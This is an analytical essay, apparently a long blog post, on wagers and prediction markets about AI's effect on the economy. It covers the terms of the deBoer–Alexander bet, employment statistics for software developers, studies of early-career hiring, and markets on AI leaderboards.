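The limit on productivity, which is output per hour worked, is much tighter than the limit on GDP. Productivity would have to grow by about 6.3% a year to rise more than 20% over three years. TBPN Digest gives its growth in 2025 as 2.7%, which would compound to only 8.3% over three years. If people worked the same number of hours, a 35% rise in GDP would require productivity to rise by roughly 35% too, well past its 20% limit. GDP could exceed its limit first only if people worked about an eighth more hours (1.35/1.20). The upper limit on GDP therefore adds very little to Alexander's chances.

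Some of the figures will also be out of date when the bet is settled. The Census Bureau normally publishes each year's income inequality figures the following September, so the latest Gini coefficient in February 2029 will describe 2027. AI would have less than two years to push it past the limit. DeBoer could fix this by naming the period each figure must cover and settling the bet once all the figures are available.

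### The chance that every condition holds

On Manifold, the price of a win for deBoer was 60% on February 18, 2026, and Manifold had it at 61% five days later. That looks far too high beside the prices of the separate conditions. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be the product of their individual chances. The five lowest prices alone give

0.71 × 0.78 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.34,

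and all 17 give only 8%.

The conditions are far from independent, because one large shock would break many of them at once. If AI replaced half of all office workers in three years, unemployment would jump, professional services would shrink, and income would probably shift toward the owners of AI companies. Most of the 17 possible failures would therefore occur in the same small set of futures, and nearly all the conditions would hold in the rest.

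The prices in the table can produce a 60% chance that all the conditions hold if the failures overlap enough. They imply a 29% chance that some job category loses half its jobs and a 22% chance that productivity grows too fast. If half the cases where productivity grows too fast also include such a job loss, the chance that at least one of these two conditions fails is 29 + 22 − 11, or 40%. If the other conditions fail only when one of these two does, deBoer has a 60% chance of winning. That is a strong assumption, since a stock market crash could break a condition even if neither of these two fails, but it is closer to the truth than assuming that the conditions are independent.

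The chance that deBoer wins can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition, here 71%. If the price of a deBoer win rose above that, a trader could profit. Suppose it rose to 75 cents while the contract that no job category loses half its jobs stayed at 71. She could buy No on the whole bet for 25 cents and Yes on the job-category contract for 71, spending 96 cents. If a category lost half its jobs, deBoer would lose and her No contract would pay $1. If none did, her Yes contract would pay $1, and both would pay if some other condition failed. Her profit is certain only if the people who settle the two markets interpret the job-category condition the same way.

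The joint prices date from February and the full list of separate prices from April, so news in between could explain some of the difference. It probably explains little, because four of the five lowest separate prices were the same on Manifold on March 8 as in April, and March 8 was less than two weeks after the joint price of 61%.

The wait until 2029 probably matters more. Even someone certain that the Gini coefficient would stay below 0.60 would earn only about 3% a year by buying Yes at 92 cents, so prices for safe conditions may be well below traders' actual estimates. One trader thought that no condition had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, except perhaps the one on job categories. An AI program that trades on the site put deBoer's overall chance of winning at 85–90%, which makes sense only if 71% is much too low for the job-categories condition.

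### How a small occupation could decide the bet

DeBoer's condition on jobs doesn't define "occupational category." The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into 22 major civilian groups, such as healthcare support, and divides these into about 830 detailed occupations. One trader on Manifold assumed that deBoer meant the major groups. Another answered that "category" means something narrower in the bureau's manual, and pointed to interpreters and translators as an occupation already exposed to AI.

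How a wager defines an occupational category matters because a rare event becomes likely when it has enough chances to happen. If every category independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2% for the 22 major groups and 56% (1 − 0.999⁸³⁰) for the 830 detailed occupations. The real chances differ between occupations and depend on one another, but the choice of definition could easily matter more than any forecast about AI.

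Kling considered the condition rash for this reason. He gave the example of a tiny category falling from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, in which case deBoer would lose the bet even though fewer than one in a thousand US workers had lost a job. In *zeshen's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

A category can even shrink without anybody losing a job. Statisticians moved personal care aides into healthcare support from another major group, which became much smaller on paper. The move accounts for a good part of the 88% growth in healthcare support employment between 2014 and 2024. One trader took that growth as a sign that the BLS's forecasts are unreliable, because the bureau had expected 23%. A similar reclassification before 2029 could make Alexander win for reasons unrelated to AI. DeBoer could avoid most of these problems by counting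 only categories that start with at least a million workers and adjusting for any reclassification.

Another trader, moozooh, refused to bet because either side could win even if events better fit the other's view. Growth just short of deBoer's limits would be unprecedented and would fit Alexander's expectations, but deBoer would win. If one small occupation collapsed in an otherwise ordinary economy, Alexander would win, even though deBoer expects roughly that future. Both objections are sound, and widening the limits further to rule out bad luck would make the first problem worse.

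### Three years or ten

According to TBPN Digest, Alexander objected to a three-year term and proposed ten years instead. The two men had not agreed on a bet when deBoer gave the interview. DeBoer called the counter-offer a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. He argued that people who believe what they say about AI shouldn't find 18% unemployment extravagant. He also pointed out that the internet and the smartphone changed daily life while US productivity growth stayed close to its mid-1990s rate. As an example of a failed prediction, he recalled a distinguished geneticist who visited his school in 1998 and told the students that, thanks to the human genome project, nobody would work as a doctor a decade later.

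This is only deBoer's side of the exchange, and the bold claim he had in mind wasn't Alexander's. According to TBPN Digest, deBoer was answering Amodei's prediction that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. The charge that Alexander has retreated should be judged against his own predictions.

Alexander published his own estimates in June 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which doesn't mention the wager. The post separates what AI can do from how fast firms adopt it. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years.

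If his probabilities are spread evenly between the dates he gives, and the speed of adoption doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, these figures imply about a 4% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work by February 2029 and about a 19% chance by February 2036. Both chances would be higher if AI that arrives early also spreads quickly, as he thinks it might, since a capable enough AI could manage its own adoption. Some of deBoer's limits could also be breached long before AI did half of all knowledge work. Still, someone with these views has good reason to prefer a ten-year deadline to a three-year one.

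Even a ten-year deadline could be too short for him. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI automates more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. A ten-year bet made in February 2026 would end before then, so he could lose it even if his forecast were right.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but he says that when it came out he gave only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as its story. This suggests that he didn't weaken his forecast in response to deBoer's challenge. DeBoer has a better case against how such forecasts reach the public. A vivid story set in the next two years makes a stronger impression than its writers' doubts about the date, so people who publish one should expect challenges with short deadlines.

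Readers put similar pressure on Alexander after the June post. On Astral Codex Ten, one argued that if AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, he should risk $1,000 to win $3,000 on a collapse in knowledge-work employment by the end of that year. Those odds match his forecast for AGI, but the outcome of the bet depends on employment. Another reader multiplied 25% by 25% to get a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would do half of knowledge work by 2030. Even if a collapse in employment by the end of 2027 were that likely, Alexander would expect to lose $750 on the bet.

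Other replies suggested that jobs might not collapse at all. One reader argued that if AI took over 90% of today's knowledge work, the remaining 10% might become far more valuable, and firms would hire more people to do it. Someone else noted that the market for programmers had barely changed even with AI writing more than 90% of code. The outcome of a bet on employment therefore depends on whether AI reduces the number of jobs as well as on how fast it is adopted, so someone enthusiastic about AI's abilities can reasonably decline the bet.

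Adoption also tends to start slowly, which makes early figures hard to interpret. Suppose AI does 1% of knowledge work today and will do half of it in ten years, along the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow. After three years it would be doing only about 4%. At that point, a sceptic's and an enthusiast's predictions for employment might be almost the same.

A win for deBoer would therefore be good evidence against some views but very weak evidence against others. Suppose he has an 85% chance of winning if AI never changes the economy much, 75% if it transforms the economy within ten years, and 20% if it does so within three. His win would multiply the odds of the sceptical view against the three-year view by 4.25, but against the ten-year view by only 1.13. Kling holds something like the ten-year view. Setting aside his worry about small job categories, Kling gave deBoer about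 a 60% chance of winning, but he expected many or all of the bet's limits to be breached within six to eight years.

But Alexander could have asked for better odds, so the short deadline doesn't fully excuse his refusal. If both men staked $5,000, the implied probability of deBoer winning would be 50%, and at Manifold's price of 60% Alexander would expect to lose $1,000. If he thought deBoer had a 75% chance of winning, he could have offered to stake up to $1,667 against deBoer's $5,000. Readers would have learned far more about his expectations for 2029 from such a counter-offer than from a demand for more time.

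Better odds wouldn't fix the bet's terms, however. The longer the odds, the more likely it is that a win for Alexander would come from a pandemic or a redefined job category rather than from AI. Alexander and deBoer could instead make two bets with the same narrower conditions, one ending in 2029 and the other in 2036, each with its own odds. DeBoer would get an early test, and Alexander could show how much of his forecast depends on the later years.

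### Other bets on economic statistics

Five other pairs have bet on narrower economic questions.

| Bettors | Subject | Deadline | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackeen and Wink | Whether the US has more software developers in June 2026 than in June 2025 | June 2026 | The economy's response in one occupation |
| Abramovitch and Remmelt | A crash in the AI market | End of 2026 | Whether adoption keeps up with investors' hopes |
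| Grilo and Manheim | US unemployment | 2027 | Speed of adoption and the response of employers |
| Brynjolfsson and Gordon | US productivity growth | End of 2029 | The economy's response |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output | 2044 | Capability, adoption and response together |

Brackeen and Wink's bet is the closest of these to the argument about AI replacing engineers, and the only one whose deadline has passed. It is also the least able to separate AI's effect on hiring from other causes. Because it compares only two months, an increase of one developer counts as much as an increase of 100,000, and surveys can't measure employment that precisely. Even an accurate count couldn't show whether AI was replacing engineers, since AI could replace some while their total number grows.

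Grilo, who also lent money as part of a bet against the end of the world, bet with David Manheim on unemployment in 2027, which leaves AI even less time to affect jobs than deBoer's deadline. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Suppose a town has 100 people in the labor force, four of them unemployed, and AI then eliminates ten jobs. If all ten workers look for new work, unemployment rises to 14%. If five of them stop looking, it rises to only 9 out of 95, or 9.5%, even though the same number of jobs are gone. Unlike a bet on unemployment alone, deBoer's covers this case with a separate condition on labor force participation.

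Marcus Abramovitch and Remmelt Ellen's bet on a market crash ends in less than three months. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so disappointing revenue could cause a crash even while the technology keeps improving. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing each year. A crash in AI shares would hurt anyone who had bet on quick profits. It would be weak evidence about whether AI can replace an engineer, and deBoer could still win his bet as long as the S&P 500 fell by no more than 60%.

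The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon made their bet on Long Bets, at even odds. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. He expects large gains once firms reorganize around AI and other digital tools, while Gordon has long argued that recent inventions do less for growth than electricity or the combustion engine did.

A single good year doesn't settle their bet. If productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, as TBPN Digest reports, growth in the other nine years would have to average more than 1.7% for Brynjolfsson to win. If growth in those years matched the past decade's average, which TBPN Digest puts at 1.4%, the ten-year average would be about 1.5% and Gordon would win. The threshold is close enough to ordinary growth that either man could win for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession in which firms lay off their least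 productive workers.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that advanced AI could bring either explosive growth or catastrophe this century, runs until 2044. Ordinary and explosive growth are easy to tell apart over such a long period. World output would grow by about 80% in 20 years at 3% a year, but would nearly quadruple in five years at 30%. No plausible recession or change in definitions could obscure a difference that large, and the bet's length gives slow adoption far more time to catch up with capability. However, it may be impossible to score either man's forecast for most of that period.

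## What employment figures can show about AI and software engineers

Bets on the whole economy reveal little about any one profession. For software engineers, the natural statistic is the number of people working as software developers, as in Ana and Ben's bet on a 20% fall between 2025 and 2028. The result of such a bet depends partly on whom statisticians classify as developers and how they count them.

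### Three surveys

The US government has three main surveys of employment, and a bet could end differently depending on which one its terms name.

| Survey | Who answers | Separate count of developers? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | Households | Yes | Monthly |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Employers | No, only industries | Monthly, with later revisions |
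| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Employers | Yes | Yearly, about a year late |

Only the household survey could settle a bet on developer employment in a particular month, such as Brackeen and Wink's, but its sample contains few developers. If interviewers found 600 in a month, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 8% (1.96/√600). The change between two separate samples would have a margin of about 11%, so a true fall of 5% would look like a rise roughly one time in five.

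The payroll survey is much larger but sorts jobs by industry, which makes it a poor guide to developers. Only 29% of them work in computer systems design, their largest industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The bureau also revises each month's figure twice as late responses arrive, and again once a year against employers' tax records, so a bet on this survey should specify which release will settle it.

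The occupational survey suits Ana and Ben best. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the latest counts, for May 2025, at 1,687,890 software developers and 92,230 computer programmers. The bureau released these counts about a year later, on May 15, 2026, so Ana and Ben will probably have to wait until spring 2029 for the figures they need. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so an engineer who loses a job and starts freelancing is no longer counted.

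The estimate also lags behind changes in employment because the bureau combines six rounds of survey answers from three years. The earliest round in the May 2025 estimate dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Statisticians update each employer's total staff from more recent records, but they still use the older answers to work out what share of the staff are developers. If all six rounds had equal weight and firms cut that share by 30% just before the last one, the estimate would drop by only about 5%, so Ana could lose the bet even if she was right about what happened in 2028.

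### Developers and programmers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts developers, who work out what users need and design software to provide it, separately from programmers, who write and test the code. The categories overlap because some developers write code too, and the bureau notes that programmers may become developers with experience. If 20,000 programmers moved into the larger developer category, through promotion or a change of job title, the programmer count would fall by 22% and the developer count would rise by 1.2% without anyone losing a job.

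The Manifold question *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%*, which has a 2032 deadline, depends on the number of computer programmers, a smaller category than software developers. A quarter of the programmers in the latest count is about 23,000 people, equal to 1.4% of the number of developers. As with deBoer's job categories, changes in a small occupation could decide the bet.

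The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow for software developers and shrink for programmers. For 2023–33, it projected growth of 17.9% for developers and a decline of 9.6% for programmers. In its latest projections, for 2025–35, growth for developers is down by nearly half, to 10%, and International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* gives a decline of 7% for programmers.

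The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment and technological progress in line with history. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that. Someone who bets that developer employment will grow by less than 10% is therefore not betting against an official forecast of what AI will do.

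A broader category avoids most disputes over job titles, but it makes a fall in developer jobs harder to see. Asterisk's *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* used "Computer and Mathematical Occupations" for an earlier forecast of AI's effect on developers. That group had 5.26 million workers in May 2025, about a third of them developers. If the number of developers fell by 20% and nothing else changed, the group would shrink by 6.4%.

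### Four possible outcomes

AI's ability to do engineers' work and the number of engineers with jobs can change separately.

| | Developer employment falls | Developer employment holds or rises |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do most of the work** | Firms use AI where they would have hired engineers | Cheaper software attracts more orders, or firms are slow to adopt AI |
| **AI can't do most of the work** | Interest rates rise, jobs move abroad, or firms make ordinary cuts and blame AI | Demand for software grows as usual, partly because firms are building AI products |

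The effect of cheaper software depends on how strongly customers respond to its price. Say that AI lets each engineer produce 50% more, that engineers' pay is the only cost, and that competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price of software then falls by a third. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price, the number of engineers changes by a factor of

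1.5^(ε − 1).

With an elasticity of 0.5, firms need 18% fewer engineers. With an elasticity of 1 they need the same number, and with 2 they need 50% more. So two people could agree on how much AI helps an engineer and still disagree about whether the profession will grow. But extra demand protects jobs only while producing software still takes engineers. If AI could do the whole job for less than an engineer costs, the extra orders would go to AI as well.

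Employment can also fall when AI isn't good enough to replace anyone. Higher interest rates make firms less willing to pay for projects that will earn money years later. Offshoring lowers the US count, though people still do the work. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales.

International Business Times reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons employers give for announced layoffs. Employers cited AI for 121,401 US job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about 20% of the total. The monthly number fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable over that period, so these numbers must mostly reflect employers' plans and how they chose to describe them. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, also pointed out that companies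 are moving money from jobs to AI whether or not AI can do those jobs. An engineer can therefore lose her job to help pay for a data center without AI taking over her work.

Because of these other causes, a job count is weak evidence about what AI can do, especially if employment doesn't fall. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most engineering work by 2028, and that developer employment has a 30% chance of falling by a fifth if it can and a 10% chance if it can't. A fall of that size would raise the chance that AI can do the work from 50% to 75%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 44%.

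### Employment so far

Software developer employment reached record levels after three years of AI use, according to Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026). TPRI's *Why hasn't AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026) puts the increase since ChatGPT's release at more than 400,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, which use a broader count than its occupational survey, put the number of developers at 1,693,800 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine, *National Employment Trends*) and 1,717,800 in 2025. That is a gain of only 24,000, or 1.4%, so either most of the 400,000 came in other years or the sources disagree.

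Vacancies are recovering too. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US postings for software developers had risen by almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026.

As with Simon and Ehrlich's metals, the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. Indeed's index of developer postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and stood at 78.1 in October 2026. Someone could truthfully report a 28% rise since the low or a fall of two-thirds since the peak. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, and AI may have weakened the link by making it easier for employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

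### Young workers, AI and remote work

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment is about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

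Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore ended 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

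This gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. They tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses a longer-running sample of firms, and its ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

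| Adjustment | Shortfall in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the shortfall, but education explains about half, and after all three adjustments the data are consistent with no shortfall. AI may still have had an effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The gap was smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

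Two other findings suggest that AI contributed. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Employment also fell mainly in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising in those where they used it as an aid.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in early-career hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. It compares changes in early-career hiring between more and less exposed occupations, regions and firms. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, so researchers who look only at AI may mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote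 work, not AI, is linked to declining*, Lambert and Schindler concluded that the fall in the early-career share of hires is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI.

The timing supports the remote-work explanation. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Other studies have similar findings. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes work by the economist Joshua Mask,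 who found lower pay for new workers in remote-friendly occupations but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

When two causes overlap this much, even very large samples may not separate their effects. If the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times as large and the margins of error are 2.3 times as wide. The estimates then depend heavily on the few jobs that score high on one measure and low on the other.

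Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure to adjust for working from home, and most of the shortfall remained. The two studies may conflict less than they seem, because they cover different periods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure changes from November 2022, so their figures leave out the earlier drop in junior hiring, which AI chatbots can't have caused. Remote work could explain much of that drop, and AI could explain some of the widening since. I don't think the evidence is good enough yet to settle a bet on which mattered more.

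Broader unemployment figures don't show whether AI is to blame either. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market, since unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, while graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

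### More code than software

If AI were already replacing engineers on a large scale, firms should be getting much more work from each engineer who remains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, pull requests per person had nearly doubled.

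Management's order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, doubling after roughly nine months. Adoption can therefore be slow even when management pushes hard for it. Each reviewer also had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, so some of the measured gain may be work that somebody will have to redo later.

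*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched AI users with similar developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

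Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard model with equal weights, output from AI's work A and human work H is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A grows by 180% and H stays the same, output grows by 24%. Even with unlimited A, output would grow by only 26%. I chose equal weights for simplicity, but the calculation shows how coding can speed up enormously while people still limit how much software a firm finishes.

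A gain of 30% is still large. If customers wanted no more software than before, firms could release the same amount with 23% fewer developers (1 − 1/1.3), more than the 20% that ZeroPath's question requires. Whether they would cut that many depends on demand. Demirer and colleagues found that four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, which is discouraging for engineers. However, many developers write software for businesses rather than app stores, and their employers may have many projects they could not afford before.

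### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of how US employment and pay will change from 2025. Its figures for software developers on October 18, 2026 include lower and upper quartiles. Forecasters gave the result a 25% chance of falling below the lower quartile and a 25% chance of exceeding the upper one.

| Forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
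|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 2027 | −5.4% | −1.1% | +2.7% |
| Employment, 2030 | −20.4% | −6.6% | +6.5% |
| Employment, 2035 | −31.1% | −11.0% | +6.2% |
| Median hourly wage, 2030 | −1.5% | +4.6% | +13.5% |
| Median hourly wage, 2035 | −0.4% | +13.1% | +28.3% |

The bureau's projection of 10% growth by 2035 lies above the upper quartile, so these forecasters gave growth that high less than a one-in-four chance. They put the chance of a 20% fall by 2030 at about 25%. Ana needs a 30% chance of such a fall by 2028 to break even, so by their estimates she has made a bad bet.

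Each forecast came from between 26 and 56 people, who disagreed more about developers in 2035 than about most other subjects. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, the professional forecaster Nathan Metzger expects the occupation to be automated first, with almost no chance of legal protection, while Adonis da Silva thinks AI could plausibly be superb at software in two years without taking over developers' jobs.

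Metaculus also asked forecasters to predict total US employment assuming that AI benchmark scores stagnate. Their median forecast for 2035 was a fall of 0.8%, compared with 3.3% without that assumption. They apparently expect most of the decline to happen only if AI keeps improving.

Developers' median pay can rise while jobs disappear if the lower-paid jobs go first. Suppose a firm employs five developers at $80,000, $90,000, $130,000, $150,000 and $170,000. If it stops employing the two lowest paid, the median rises from $130,000 to $150,000, although nobody has had a raise. Bettors who want wages to measure demand would do better to use the pay of people who stay in the same job, or the salaries firms offer new graduates.

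### Bets that separate ability from jobs

Ana and Ben could learn more from two bets than from one. The first would be on whether AI passes a blind trial on engineers' real work, like the one drafted earlier. The second would apply only if AI passes, and would be on whether developer employment falls over the next three years relative to employment in a less exposed occupation. Ben could then lose the first bet but still win the second if he is right about how employers respond.

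Engineers outside software are one possible comparison. There were 1.8 million of them in May 2025, about as many as developers. If developer employment fell by 12% and theirs fell by 8%, the relative fall would be only 4.3% (1 − 0.88/0.92), because both groups would have shared most of the decline. No comparison is perfect, since other engineers use AI too and fewer can work from home. It would be sensible to agree on several comparison occupations in advance and use their average.

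A third bet could cover hiring, which changes before total employment does. If a tenth of developers leave their jobs each year and firms normally replace them all, halving the number of new hires would reduce employment by only 5% in the first year. For young workers, bettors could use the indicators that Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish from the ADP data, but the terms would have to specify the method. An early version of their study reported a headline decline of 13% for July 2025, while their current measure gives 15% for the same month.

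Comparing developers with other occupations makes a fall in developer employment much easier to interpret. In the earlier example, developer employment had a 10% chance of falling by a fifth even if AI couldn't do the work. If measuring the fall against other occupations cut that chance to 2% and changed nothing else, a fall would raise the probability that AI can do the work from 50% to 94%. Without a fall, the probability would still be 42%, because firms may be slow to adopt AI or may want more software. If employment stays steady, someone who wants to know what AI can do needs the result of the trial.

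## What live prediction markets have said about AI

The most heavily traded AI contracts, on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, usually depend on whose model is at the top of a leaderboard on a given day, so settling them doesn't require recruiting companies or hiring reviewers. Traders have put far less money into contracts on how capable AI will become. The prices of the most heavily traded contracts are therefore better evidence about competition between companies than about progress in the technology.

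### What people trade

The table gives examples of the main kinds of contract, with prices from different months of 2026.

| Contract | Date of price | Price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the best model at the end of November | November 24 | Google, 97% | $1.95 million, including Kalshi's version |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public | Early November | $1.5–1.75 trillion, 66% | $319,000 |
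| AI industry downturn by the end of 2026 | August 23 | 12% | $2.9 million |
| Release of GPT-5.5 by April 23 | April 23 | 93% | Not reported |
| When OpenAI will achieve AGI | January | Before 2028, 23%; before 2030, 40% | $507,000 |

Contracts on which AI model is best are by far the most popular. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the monthly contracts from August 2025 to October 2026, and trading on Polymarket's alone totals about $202 million. Arena's text leaderboard determines which contracts pay out. On November 24, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 1,539 points, and another Google model, Argon, had 1,528. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer only about 51.6% of the time. Each Kalshi contract names a single model, so with that lead, a contract on Carbon would pay a full dollar and one on Argon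 would pay nothing.

Another measure can put a different company first. In November, Polymarket traders were almost certain that Google would have the month's "best" model. That same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of test results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

A ranking also doesn't show how good the models are. Google's chance of finishing first could be the same whether every company's next model is twice as capable or no better. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* describes a contract that comes closer to measuring progress, because it pays if any model reaches a given score. By early June it had attracted $95,000 in total, including $38 in the previous 24 hours, while Polymarket's contract on which company would have the best model in June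 drew $22.3 million.

Release-date contracts are an imperfect measure of AI progress because they depend on a company's schedule. A disappointing model can come out on time, and a company may hold back a very capable one because it is dangerous. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price of a contract on GPT-5.5's release by April 23 rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Such contracts can attract large bets; The Information put those on one OpenAI model at nearly $10 million.

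Valuations contain more information about AI, but they also reflect many other factors. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the market probability of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Traders apparently decided that the company would lose little business because of the order. By November, the favorite range in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* was $1.5–1.75 trillion. Investors clearly expected customers to pay a great deal for AI, but the figure also depends on competition, interest rates and stock market sentiment.

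Polymarket's contract on a downturn, *AI bubble burst by...?*, is almost entirely about share prices. It resolves to yes only if at least three events on a list occur, one of which is Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their record. The price of the contract on OpenAI achieving AGI comes from a list of contracts published by Solflare, a crypto wallet. If a company announcement settles that contract, as with similar ones, OpenAI partly controls the outcome. In late 2025, The Information found Manifold's play-money traders evenly split on the broader question of whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036.

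### Why company news dominates

A contract that ends this month ties up a trader's money for only a few weeks, so she loses almost nothing by waiting. She also finds out quickly whether she was right and can bet again. On Solflare's list, a contract on which AI would be best on January 24 had drawn $882,000, well above the total for the contract on OpenAI and AGI.

An exchange can also settle a leaderboard contract by checking a web page. The blind trial of engineers' work described earlier would cost $120,000 in reviewers' time alone, and no exchange would spend that much to settle a contract with $95,000 of trading.

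Exchanges offer what people want to trade, which is largely sport. Another edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, from early 2026, puts sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Alexander lists questions he would rather see, such as whether bigger models will lead all the way to AGI and whether selling US chips to China will help it win the AI race. Many of them have distant deadlines, are conditional on other events or are hard to settle. He thinks these problems could be solved, but that exchanges have little reason to try while sports betting is growing so fast.

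Contracts on how many firms use AI would be more relevant to jobs. PYMNTS's *The AI Prediction Market* describes a plan with the exchange Crypto.com to offer such contracts and settle them using PYMNTS's own monthly and quarterly measurements. PYMNTS would then both sponsor the market and supply the data that settles it, and its staff could see the results before traders did. Even a fair measure of adoption wouldn't show whether AI replaces engineers.

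### How accurate the prices have been

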